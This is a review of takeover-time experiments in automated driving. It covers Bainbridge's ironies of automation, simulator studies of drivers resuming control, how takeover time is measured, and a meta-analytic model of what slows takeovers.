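# Takeover-time experiments and out-of-the-loop performance in supervisory control

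## Supervisory control and Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In supervisory control, a machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots using autopilot, chemical plant operators, and drivers whose cars steer themselves all work this way. Takeover experiments usually put such a person in a simulator and let the automation reach a point it cannot handle. The experimenters then record how long the person takes to resume control, how much of the situation the person understands by then, and how well the person acts.

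Gold, Damböck and colleagues reported one such experiment, run in a BMW driving simulator, in *Take over!* (2013). The car drove itself along a three-lane freeway at 120 km/h while the driver worked on a visual search task, which half the drivers did on a handheld tablet and the rest on a screen in the center console. The experimenters had told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it issued a takeover request, a signal to resume control. After an average of about 14 minutes, a tone sounded just as the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed an accident in the driver's lane, 5 seconds ahead for some drivers and 7 seconds for others. Drivers with 5 seconds made their first deliberate steering input after 2.27 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds after 3.65. Most of those who changed lanes checked the side mirror, but only a minority looked over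 the shoulder into the blind spot. The experimenters had kept the middle lane empty, but on a real road another vehicle might have been there.

An amendment to UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2023, raised the speed limit for automated lane keeping to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

### In, on and out of the loop

The term supervisory control comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report summaries back. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, replaces the staff in this analogy with a computer. Under its strict definition, the computer has to close the control loop itself. It senses the surroundings, acts on them and corrects its own actions without waiting for the person,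 as a self-steering car does. Under the broader definition, the computer need only translate commands into detailed actions, or data into displays.

They also described how every supervisor goes through a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary and learning from the result. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger hurrying over and presses the button to reopen the doors. That intervention is easy because the operator was already looking at the doors. Takeover experiments study the same step from monitoring to intervening when the person was looking at something else.

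Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, traced an early use of the phrase "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. They found that later authors disagreed about its meaning, with some using it for drivers who had their hands off the wheel and others for drivers who had their attention off the road. A working group of academics and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan agreed that drivers are in the loop when they control the car and monitor the situation, on the loop when they have given up physical control but still monitor, and out of the loop when they do not monitor, even with both hands on the wheel. Supervisors have by definition handed over moment-to-moment control, so they are out of the loop when they no longer follow what the system does.

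Merat and colleagues tied monitoring to situation awareness, so it involves more than looking at the road. The psychologist Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1995 as perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and anticipating what comes next.

Researchers can explain a driver's poor response by saying the driver was out of the loop only if they have other evidence of that state. Merat and colleagues allowed that one can assume drivers are out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than manual drivers do, but they also saw the need to separate the state from its consequences. They asked for measures of monitoring, such as where the driver looks, alongside measures of control.

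How far out of the loop a driver may go depends on the level of driving automation. The usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take control at any time (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *levels of automation*). At Level 3, the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, termed a "request to intervene" in an older chart (SAE International, *automated driving*). According to a note in an earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Much of the research on takeovers is about whether this gives the driver enough time.

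The levels describe what the design expects of the driver, regardless of how the driver behaves. Someone who stops watching the road while using a driver assistance feature is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. This gap between role and behavior is likely to matter more as Level 2 systems improve. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, describes a current Level 2 system that drives through a city from starting point to destination, while the driver must keep hands on the wheel and supervise throughout. At Level 3, regulators have begun to require checks on the driver as well as the car. Beijing Business Today reporter 蔺 (2026) explains in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that China's mandatory standard for automated driving, due to take effect in July 2027, requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over.

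### Bainbridge's argument

Researchers, including Gold and colleagues, still cite *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) to explain why a competent, licensed driver should need monitoring of this kind. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote the paper about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

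Bainbridge starts with the designer's motives. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and inefficient tries to replace the operator with automation. But designers' own mistakes can become a major source of operating problems. Designers can also automate only what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, perhaps with little support. In practice, the operator monitors the automation and takes over when it fails.

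An operator who takes over needs manual skill to stabilize the process. Bainbridge compared how experienced and inexperienced operators move a plant from one steady output to another. An experienced operator makes few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and makes the output oscillate around the target. She argued that physical skills decline without use, starting with the fine judgment of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become a novice, who has to make each change and wait to see its effect. When a reading looks wrong, such an operator cannot easily tell whether the plant or the adjustment is at fault. By the time an operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

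Taking over also requires knowing how the process behaves, so that the operator can diagnose the fault. People retrieve knowledge well if they use it often, and Bainbridge held that knowledge of the process develops only through trying things and seeing whether they work. She thought that people would not retain what they learned in a classroom without practice. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

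The operator also needs a picture of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge stressed that this picture consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already made and keeps in mind for later use, rather than raw readings, and that it takes time to build. As evidence, she noted that operators of manually run plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must take over at once has no time to build this picture and has to act on minimal information.

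Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated process effectively. Even a highly motivated operator cannot sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Asking the operator to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, she saw that operators cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was installed to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable that judgment of the results is.

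Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because operators of a system that hardly ever fails get none of the practice that comes from dealing with frequent alarms.

### What she had evidence for

Few of Bainbridge's now-familiar claims rested on data in 1983. She supported the contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators with studies from a 1974 collection edited by Edwards and Lees, and the half-hour limit on vigilance with Mackworth's 1950 experiments. For the claim that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, she cited a comment by Ephrath and Young (1981), who had compared the two roles in detecting aircraft control failures.

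Bainbridge based the rest on reasoning or experience of plants. She cited no study showing that experienced operators lose skill during years of monitoring, although researchers have since measured losses in pilots. To support her claim that unused knowledge decays, she asked readers to think of a school subject they had once passed an exam in. She also gave no source for her observation that operators arrive early for their shifts. Even if this is typical, it shows that operators find arriving early worthwhile, not how long they need to understand the state of the plant. Evidence from plants that change over hours is also of little use for estimating how many seconds a driver needs to take over.

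Some of the evidence Bainbridge cited favors automation. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but performed better with the autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse (1981) found that pilots on autopilot reported less planning in abnormal flying conditions and more planning in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. So automation can improve a supervisor's grasp of events when the workload is high enough. Bainbridge's argument also had support that she did not cite. Merat and colleagues point to experiments by Wickens and Kessel (1979, 1981) in which people outside the manual control loop were slower to notice a change in how the system responded and recovered less well than those inside it.

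### Remedies, and a later objection

Bainbridge's recommendations depend mostly on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practiced until they are automatic, which takes frequent sessions in a high-fidelity simulator. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

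Her other proposals were meant to keep the supervisor capable. Operators could run the plant by hand briefly each shift. Training should teach general strategies, since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Automation should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it is out of control. She advised against faking failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

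In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied Bainbridge's method to human factors, the discipline that took up her work. They argue that it has always compared people unfavourably with machines, and that it treats variability in human performance as a liability to remove through training, design or automation. They regard this variability as an asset, because actual work never quite matches the work that designers imagined and people fill the gap by improvising. In one of their cases, operating room staff had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every procedure to make it usable. They also name an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, the "substitution principle" that a machine can replace a person at one task without changing anything else. The principle holds only when the parts of a system do not interact.

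As a criticism of Bainbridge herself this seems to me too strong a reading to give it.

Bainbridge also complained of designers who see the operator only as unreliable, and she closed by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The objection applies more strongly to takeover experiments. An experimenter scripts one event and decides in advance what a good response looks like, so departures from it count as errors. Gold and colleagues, for instance, treated swerves onto the hard shoulder as a sign that drivers had too little time. Such experiments can show how people cope with a failure the designer foresaw, but they provide much less evidence of what people contribute when a failure is unforeseen.

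### Four predictions

Bainbridge ran no takeover experiment, but her claims are definite enough to test.

| Bainbridge's claim | Prediction | Measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching from monitoring to controlling takes time | Slow response | Time to first deliberate input, compared with manual drivers facing the same event | Supervisors respond as fast as manual drivers |
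| The picture of the current state builds up slowly | Poor understanding | Glances at mirrors and traffic; questions about the scene | Supervisors know as much as manual drivers when they first act |
| Skill fades, and a supervisor acts on little information | Clumsy action | Peak acceleration, unsteady steering, collisions | Supervisors act as smoothly as manual drivers with the same time left |
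| People watch poorly for rare events | Missed failures | Share of unannounced failures noticed, and the delay | Detection holds up through long, uneventful watches |

The simulator results fit the first of these predictions. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, manual drivers heard no warning tone but still reacted in roughly half the time that supervisors took. However, supervisors who had 7 seconds to respond reacted later than those who had 5. People evidently use some of the time they have, so a late response does not by itself show that the driver was unable to act sooner.

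*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident researchers at UDV, gives the clearest figures on drivers' understanding of the situation. The researchers tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a static simulator. After a highly distracting drive, 90 percent had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7 seconds and had switched the automation off within 7 to 8. The first glances at the mirror and the speedometer took 12 to 15 seconds. Many drivers seem to have taken control of the car before checking what was behind them or how fast they were going. The missing shoulder checks in the BMW simulator are weaker evidence of the same problem, because the manual drivers there wore no eye tracker and nobody knows whether they would have looked.

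The evidence on clumsy action is mixed. The supervisors in the BMW simulator reached peak accelerations two to three times those of the manual drivers, but the manual groups in that analysis had only five and eight members. UDV also observed collisions and critical situations after takeovers, but found them to a similar extent in purely manual driving. Neither study tests whether skill fades. Drivers don't forget how to steer in 14 minutes, so any clumsiness after so short a drive must have another cause, such as being unaware of the surrounding traffic or having too little time. Testing whether skill fades requires people who have relied on automation for months or years.

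An experiment that uses a takeover request also cannot test whether drivers miss failures, because the tone alerts them. Gold and colleagues excluded four drivers from the analysis because the accident had caught their attention. This suited a study of the worst case but removed the people who were still watching. To test Bainbridge's claim about monitoring, an experimenter has to omit the tone and let the automation run without incident for longer than Mackworth's half hour.

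## Setting up a takeover experiment and timing the response

Before timing a takeover, an experimenter has to choose the drivers, the simulator, what to tell the drivers about the automation, what they will do while the car drives itself, and which hazard they will meet. Each choice affects the measured times. The BMW experiment by Gold and colleagues is a useful example because many later researchers adopted its way of timing a response, and Christian Gold later varied its design in further experiments.

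### Participants and simulator

The 32 people in the automated car all worked for BMW. Their average age was 27.6, three quarters of them were men, and 15 had driven in a simulator before. Carmaker employees may understand driver assistance better than customers do, or trust it more, but it is uncertain whether this makes them take over faster. Part 2 of the International Organization for Standardization's technical report *Road vehicles* (ISO/TR 21959, 2020) cites some studies in which drivers' knowledge of the system affected their takeovers and others in which instructions made little difference.

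Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, compared drivers under 28 with drivers over 60 and found no difference in takeover time, but the older drivers braked harder and kept a larger margin before a collision. An experimenter who tests only young drivers may therefore get the times about right but misjudge how older drivers maneuver.

Simulators let people crash safely, but they do not reproduce all the forces of driving. BMW's simulator was a complete car on a moving platform that, according to Gold, could reproduce accelerations of up to about 2.5 m/s². Drivers taking over from the automation reached average peaks of around 6 or 7 m/s², so they could not feel how hard they were braking or swerving. In a real car, some of them might have eased off.

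Takeover times on the road can also differ from those in simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, used data from four vehicle manufacturers to calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds in real cars, against 2.72 seconds across published experiments. The simulator may explain only part of this difference, because the people in the manufacturers' cars were presumably watching the road for failures, while many of the experimental participants were busy with something else.

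### Instructions and the non-driving task

Gold and his co-authors told drivers that the system was flawless so that they would become absorbed in the search task. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, instead told participants in Daimler's simulator beforehand that the car might meet situations it could not handle, and that they would then have only a limited time before the system switched itself off. A driver who expects a request will probably keep checking the road. The first instruction therefore suits a study of the worst case, while the second is closer to what a careful owner would know.

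Neither instruction can reproduce the effects of months of ownership. According to ISO, short experience with a system tends to improve takeovers because drivers learn its limits, but long experience with few or no interruptions can make them trust it too much and take over worse. Participants with 15 minutes' experience of the automation have had little time to become complacent.

The BMW drivers worked on the search task for 30 seconds at a time, with one-minute breaks, and a graph of their score encouraged them to keep going. The takeover request always came while they were working, so the results describe people interrupted during an absorbing task rather than at a random moment of the drive. Whether they held the tablet or looked at a screen in the center console made no significant difference, but the groups were so small that only a large difference would have shown up.

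Other tasks can affect the speed and smoothness of a takeover differently. When Gold gave 24 drivers four different tasks, they took over slowest but swerved most gently with a mainly manual task. They took over fastest with a memory task that left their eyes and hands free. An experimenter should also consider what the driver has to put down. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who is eating and may have decided what to do before finding somewhere to put the food.

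### The hazard and the time budget

Gold chose a stationary vehicle in the driver's lane because it is a common cause of real collisions, puts drivers under enough time pressure to show the best they can do, and is easy for other laboratories to reproduce. A car in front has to hide the crashed vehicle, since a driver who glanced up early would otherwise have more time than the experimenter intended. He conceded that a future automated car would probably handle this situation itself, or at least brake for it. The scenario tests human ability under pressure and does not predict which situations will require a takeover.

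When the car in front hides the crash and then swerves aside, participants may simply follow it. In some of his later drives, Gold therefore made the obstacle appear out of nowhere, which is unnatural but gives participants no cue about how to respond. Zeeb and colleagues sent a convoy past in the left lane so that drivers could only brake. This makes reaction times easier to compare, but the experimenter learns nothing about how drivers choose between braking and steering.

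When there is no hazard, drivers take over at their own pace. The trade publication EE World reported an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 drivers on an ordinary simulated motorway took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

Two laboratories can report different time budgets for the same situation, depending on whether they account for the car's own braking. In the Daimler simulator, the participant's car followed an SUV at 120 km/h with a gap of 2.5, 3.0 or 3.5 seconds. The SUV swerved 50 meters short of a broken-down vehicle, which added 1.5 seconds at that speed. At constant speed, participants would have reached the obstacle after 4.0, 4.5 or 5.0 seconds. But the car began to brake gently as it issued the takeover request, so Zeeb and colleagues gave the budgets as 4.9, 5.7 and 6.6 seconds.

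The 6.6-second budget at Daimler and the 5-second budget at BMW thus began at the same speed and the same distance from the obstacle, about 167 meters. Comparing the two requires knowing the speed, the distance and what the automation does after the request.

### Control group and repeated takeovers

A slow response to a hidden crash might only mean that the crash was hard to avoid, so Gold and colleagues had a second group of 17 employees drive the same route by hand to find out how much the automation contributed. Motion sickness and technical problems reduced this group to 13. The experimenters asked these drivers to stay in the right lane at 120 km/h, and kept the car in front far ahead so that nobody would have a reason to overtake it before the crash came into view.

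The manual drivers heard no warning tone, so the two groups differed in more than the automation. The experimenters expected that a tone would have made the manual drivers even faster. Gold later ran a fairer comparison, in which manual drivers also heard the warning and did the same memory task as one of the automated groups. The manual drivers still began their maneuvers sooner, so the missing tone does not explain why the supervisors in the first experiment were slower.

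Each person in the first experiment encountered the crash only once, because people learn from a takeover and a second one would not surprise them. This design yields at most one response per participant. The experimenters obtained 41 usable responses from 49 participants, and 13 of those responses came from manual drivers. Gold later had people take over three, four or twelve times, which gave him 753 takeovers for his statistical models. The models showed that drivers improve with practice along a roughly logarithmic curve, with the largest gains over the first few attempts. Zeeb and colleagues chose a compromise in which participants first experienced two easy takeovers with a budget of 12 seconds, and only the third, critical one counted.

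The right choice depends on which drivers the result should describe. An average over twelve takeovers in one afternoon describes drivers with recent practice. The owner of a reliable Level 3 car may drive for months before the first urgent request, and only a participant's first takeover resembles that. An experimenter who needs many takeovers per person can at least report the first one separately.

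### Events on the clock

The first part of the ISO report times the response from the takeover request. If something fails outside the automation and there is no request, as with a flat tire, timing starts at the first sign of the failure that a driver could perceive. An experimenter can then time several events in the driver's response with an eye tracker, a sensor in the steering wheel and the simulator's records.

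The average times below are for drivers doing a visual task. The time of the first eye movement comes from Gold. The times for eyes on the road and hands on the wheel come from a 2014 paper by Gold and Bengler, as cited by Zeeb and colleagues. The braking and steering times come from the BMW experiment.

| Event | What the experimenter looks for | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|
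| First eye movement | Eyes leave the non-driving task | 0.41 s | – |
| Eyes on road | First look at the scene ahead | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Hands on wheel | First touch of the steering wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate braking | Brake pedal passes 10% of its travel | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | Steering wheel passes 2 degrees | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |

With a time budget of 7 seconds instead of 5, drivers put their hands on the wheel only 0.3 seconds later but began to steer 1.4 seconds later. They held the wheel for about 1.9 seconds before steering, up from about 0.8. They seem to have spent most of the added delay holding the wheel and working out what to do.

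Zeeb and colleagues had a model that would account for this. A driver moves hands and feet into position while taking in the scene and choosing an action. Deciding usually takes longer, so it determines the takeover time. Their experiment supported the model. They grouped drivers by how they divided their gaze between the road and the task. All the groups got into position equally quickly, but the group with the riskiest gaze behavior reacted late and more often inappropriately. McDonald and colleagues added a separate visual process to the model, in which the driver looks at the road ahead and then scans more widely, and pointed out that any of the processes can be the slowest.

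### What counts as taking over

Researchers agree much more on when to start timing a takeover than on when to stop. Liang and colleagues trace the usual definition of takeover time, the interval from the request to the start of manual driving, to ISO 21959. They found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands on the wheel or after pressing a button, and others stop at the first conscious steering or braking. ISO's wording allows both. It calls the decisive event a "significant driver intervention", which usually means an action on the main controls but can also mean pressing a button that switches the automation off.

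Suppose that a driver touches the wheel after 1.5 seconds, presses the off button after 1.7 and starts to steer around an obstacle after 2.3. Researchers have used "takeover time" or "reaction time" for the time to each of these kinds of event. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (2021), reviewed 71 papers and found that 30 measured the time until the driver switched off the automation, while 25 measured the time until the first maneuver. Liang and colleagues prefer the time to the first conscious input, partly because the time to physical readiness changes little from one situation to another. This seems the right choice for judging whether a human fallback will be ready, because a driver who is holding the wheel but does not yet know where to steer is of little use as a fallback.

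Even then, the experimenter has to identify a conscious input in the simulator data. People jog the steering wheel when they take hold of it and make small corrections to keep the car straight. Gold and colleagues therefore set limits below which an input did not count. They judged that steering of less than 2 degrees only stabilizes the car, and that pressing the brake pedal through less than 10 percent of its travel produces no noticeable deceleration. They based these limits on their participants' data and on what they considered reasonable. The limits have since become the most common, but Cao and colleagues also found studies that used limits from 0.25 to 10 degrees of steering and from 0.036 to 10 percent of brake travel.

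The choice of steering-angle limit matters more when the driver turns the wheel slowly. At a steady 10 degrees per second, the wheel passes 0.25 degrees almost at once, 2 degrees after 0.2 seconds and 10 degrees after one second. Two laboratories using different limits could therefore report takeover times almost a second apart for the same movement, nearly as large as the difference between the 5- and 7-second groups. A very low limit also risks counting an accidental nudge as a decision, while a very high one can miss a good response entirely, since a gentle lane change at freeway speed may not need 10 degrees.

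Reported takeover times also depend on whether a study measures braking, steering or whichever came first. Gold and colleagues wrote that drivers braked about a second before they steered, but their averages differ by only 0.2 seconds with the short budget and 0.55 with the long one. Some drivers only braked and others only steered, so the two averages describe partly different people. It is safest to keep every event separate in the data so that other researchers can apply their own definition. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports separate times for the button, the steering wheel and the pedals alongside an overall takeover time.

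### Why two more seconds did not close the gap

The drivers with 7 seconds used more than half of the extra two seconds before acting. Those who steered began 1.38 seconds later than those in the 5-second group, so their takeover buffer, the time left before the crash, was only 0.62 seconds longer (3.35 seconds versus 2.73). For those who braked, it was 0.96 seconds longer (3.90 seconds versus 2.94).

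To judge the maneuvers, Gold and colleagues combined sideways acceleration and forward or backward acceleration into a single figure,

$$a = \sqrt{a_{\text{lateral}}^2 + a_{\text{longitudinal}}^2},$$

and took its highest value after the request. Tires can transfer only so much force to the road, and a car close to that limit becomes unstable. Supervisors with 5 seconds averaged 6.81 m/s² and manual drivers 2.89. With 7 seconds the averages were 5.67 and 1.78. So the extra time made both groups gentler, and the ratio between them actually rose from a little over two to a little over three. The difference between the two groups of supervisors was not statistically significant (p = 0.42). On this measure, at least, the experiment does not establish that a shorter budget makes for a rougher takeover.

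A shorter takeover buffer cannot fully explain why the supervisors were rougher than the manual drivers. The manual drivers in the 5-second condition intervened after 1.23 seconds on average, excluding one driver who changed lanes before the crash was visible. That left them about 3.8 seconds, roughly as long as the supervisors in the 7-second condition had after their first input. Yet the supervisors' peak accelerations were about twice as high. The experimenters concluded that two extra seconds do not fully make up for having to get oriented after being out of the loop. This is plausible, since a manual driver has had the chance to see whether the next lane is free, whereas a supervisor has to find out in the same few seconds or act without knowing.

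The choice of maneuver supports the same conclusion. Gold and colleagues report that more than half of the supervisors braked, while the manual drivers steered around the crash and hardly used the brakes. They interpreted braking as a way to gain time to decide. Three of the supervisors with 5 seconds either came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. But hard braking itself raises peak acceleration, so the acceleration figures partly reflect a decision to brake, which may be sensible for a driver who does not know what is in the next lane.

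Glances also indicated how much the supervisors knew. Few of those who moved to the middle lane looked in the rearview mirror, and supervisors checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often when they had 5 seconds than when they had 7.

These results come from very few people. The analysis included 15 supervisors with a 5-second budget and 13 with a 7-second budget, and the average of 1.23 seconds for manual drivers comes from four people. The acceleration average for the manual group seems to include the driver who changed lanes early, which would make manual driving look smoother than it was. Supervisors also varied widely. The 7-second group averaged 5.67 m/s², with a standard deviation of 3.94 m/s². I would not put much weight on the exact ratio between supervisors and manual drivers, but the direction of the difference is believable because it was statistically significant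 at both budgets and manual drivers also reacted sooner in the later experiment with a warning tone.

Because the middle lane was empty, a driver also gained nothing from taking an extra half second to check the blind spot. In later experiments, Gold filled the neighboring lanes with dense traffic, and drivers braked harder and crashed more often.

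## Finding what makes takeovers slower or faster

One experiment can vary only two or three conditions, and laboratories rarely vary the same ones in the same way, so finding out what slows takeovers in general requires pooling results. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. They accepted braking, steering or a button press as the end of the takeover, so their data mix the definitions that researchers disagree about.

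Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one condition. The averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Near the fast end, participants braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. The slowest group had a countdown that gave them a minute to take over. The mean of all 520 is 2.72 seconds, but it depends on what experimenters chose to test, so it shouldn't be treated as a constant of human performance. Zhang and colleagues rated the situations behind 295 of the averages as highly urgent, for example because a collision was at most 8 seconds away.

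### Three analyses of the same studies

Zhang and colleagues first compared conditions within single experiments. They took pairs of conditions that differed in one respect, such as a handheld versus a mounted tablet, subtracted one average takeover time from the other, and averaged these differences across studies. Both conditions in a pair used the same simulator and hazard, so the one thing that changed probably caused the difference in takeover time.

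| Comparison within a study | Average change in takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Larger instead of smaller time budget | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | 4 or 5 |
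| Eyes closed instead of alert without a task | +1.19 s | 4 or 5 |
| Request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s | 4 or 5 |
| Surrounding traffic instead of none | +0.49 s | 4 or 5 |

Zhang and colleagues' best-supported comparison draws on only 17 studies, so they also correlated all 520 average takeover times with 18 features of the experiments, such as the participants' age and the urgency of the situation. This uses far more data but can confuse one cause with another. For example, drivers who had to choose between braking and steering took over in 2.66 seconds on average, while those who only had to keep the car in its lane on a straight road took 3.43 seconds. A harder choice should take longer, but the result was probably reversed because experimenters tend to put hard choices into urgent scenarios.

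Finally, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effects of several features at once and allows for some studies having generally faster or slower times than others. This separates much of the effect of urgency from that of difficulty, but the model can only account for features that someone recorded.

Agreement between the analyses matters because they have different weaknesses. A comparison within a few experiments may find a real cause that operates only in those experiments, while a correlation across all of them may be widespread but not causal. Urgency and handheld devices have large effects in all three analyses, so neither weakness explains these effects well. But the analyses draw on the same 129 studies, only five of which used a real car, so if simulators distort takeover times, the results of all three will be distorted in the same way.

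### A worked example

The model predicts the natural logarithm of the average takeover time. It starts from 1.0620 and adds a coefficient for each condition that applies. Because the scale is logarithmic, each condition lengthens or shortens the takeover time by a fixed proportion.

| Condition | Coefficient | Multiplies takeover time by |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or higher (instead of Level 2) | +0.2850 | 1.33 |
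| Request includes a sound | −0.2129 | 0.81 |
| Request includes vibration | −0.1801 | 0.84 |
| Visual non-driving task | +0.0975 | 1.10 |
| Handheld device | +0.2310 | 1.26 |
| Medium urgency (instead of low) | −0.2193 | 0.80 |
| High urgency (instead of low) | −0.4658 | 0.63 |
| Other road users to take into account | +0.1821 | 1.20 |

Zhang and colleagues chose a baseline that resembles most of the experiments. A Level 3 car sounds an alert in an urgent situation while the driver does a visual task on a mounted screen, with no other traffic to consider. The sum is

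$$1.0620 + 0.2850 - 0.2129 + 0.0975 - 0.4658 = 0.7658,$$

and $e^{0.7658}$ gives 2.15 seconds. Suppose now that the driver is holding the device, the situation is not urgent and there are other vehicles around. The high-urgency term drops out and two others come in:

$$1.0620 + 0.2850 - 0.2129 + 0.0975 + 0.2310 + 0.1821 = 1.6447.$$

The predicted takeover time is now about 5.2 seconds, well over twice the baseline, for the same automation and the same alert.

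Because the effects multiply, a handheld device delays drivers more in less urgent situations. It adds 0.56 seconds to the baseline but 1.07 seconds in the slower case. The form of the model guarantees this pattern, so it needs separate support. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues reviewed experiments on what drivers do during automated driving and found that handheld tasks did cause larger delays in less urgent situations. In one simulator experiment, drivers who had to steer needed 2.8 seconds with a handheld tablet and 2.25 with a mounted one. On real roads in uncritical traffic, drivers reading a magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, against 3.5 for drivers playing Tetris on a mounted screen.

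The model is much better at comparing conditions than at predicting what a particular laboratory will measure. Zhang and colleagues estimated a between-study variance of 0.1357 on the logarithmic scale, which is a standard deviation of about 0.37. If studies are normally distributed on that scale, about a third of those running the baseline condition would have an underlying average below 1.5 seconds or above 3.1 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unrecorded differences, such as driving speed or the intensity of the alert, account for some of this variation. A carmaker could therefore use the coefficients to decide whether tablets or traffic are the greater concern, but would still have to measure takeover times in its own car.

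### Why people take longer when they have longer

The time budget has one of the largest effects on takeover time in the data, so takeover time is not simply the time a person needs. McDonald and colleagues plotted average takeover times against budgets from 3 to 30 seconds and found that each additional second of budget was associated with about 0.27 seconds of additional takeover time. Gold and others had earlier estimated 0.33 seconds for budgets between 5 and 7.8 seconds. At the lower rate, a driver given ten more seconds would take over 2.7 seconds later and still have 7.3 more seconds to carry out the maneuver.

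Zhang and colleagues took their explanation from Heikki Summala's review of braking in ordinary driving, which distinguished a driver's ability to react quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with a crashed car 5 seconds ahead reacts about as fast as possible, while one with 15 seconds has no need to hurry and can check the mirrors and sit up properly before taking over. McDonald and colleagues cite an analysis that found the same pattern in manual driving, where drivers in rear-end emergencies acted 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later for each additional second they had.

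Motivation to finish a task can also make takeovers less safe. In an experiment that Jarosch and colleagues describe, drivers earned money for every texting task they finished. Just before they completed one, the car asked them to take over for a sharp bend 8 seconds away. In about 70 percent of cases, the drivers kept typing and took over with one hand on the wheel. They could have used both hands but preferred to finish the task. In another experiment, drivers reacted faster when the screen went black at the moment of the request, which is a simple remedy if the task runs on the car's own display.

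Motivation is unlikely to explain the whole effect of the time budget. A driver who collides before acting has no takeover time to record, so a short budget removes the slowest responses from the average and makes takeovers look faster than they are. A distant obstacle is also harder to judge than a near one, and some drivers may wait because they cannot yet tell what to do.

Not every experiment finds that drivers take over more slowly when they have a larger time budget. Liang and colleagues list one in which drivers took over in 1.75 seconds with a 4-second budget and 1.79 with 7 seconds. In another, the average rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 with 11, then fell to 3.08 with 15. Perhaps drivers stop using extra time once they have looked around and settled into position. A straight line fitted to all the studies would hide any such leveling off.

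Anyone deriving a time budget from measured takeover times needs to consider how urgent the scenario was. A driver who takes 5 seconds when there is plenty of time might take 2.5 if a crash were close, but may skip the mirror check to do so. An experimenter has to decide whether to measure how fast drivers can take over or how fast they normally do, and choose the urgency of the scenario to match.

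### Busy hands, alerts and traffic

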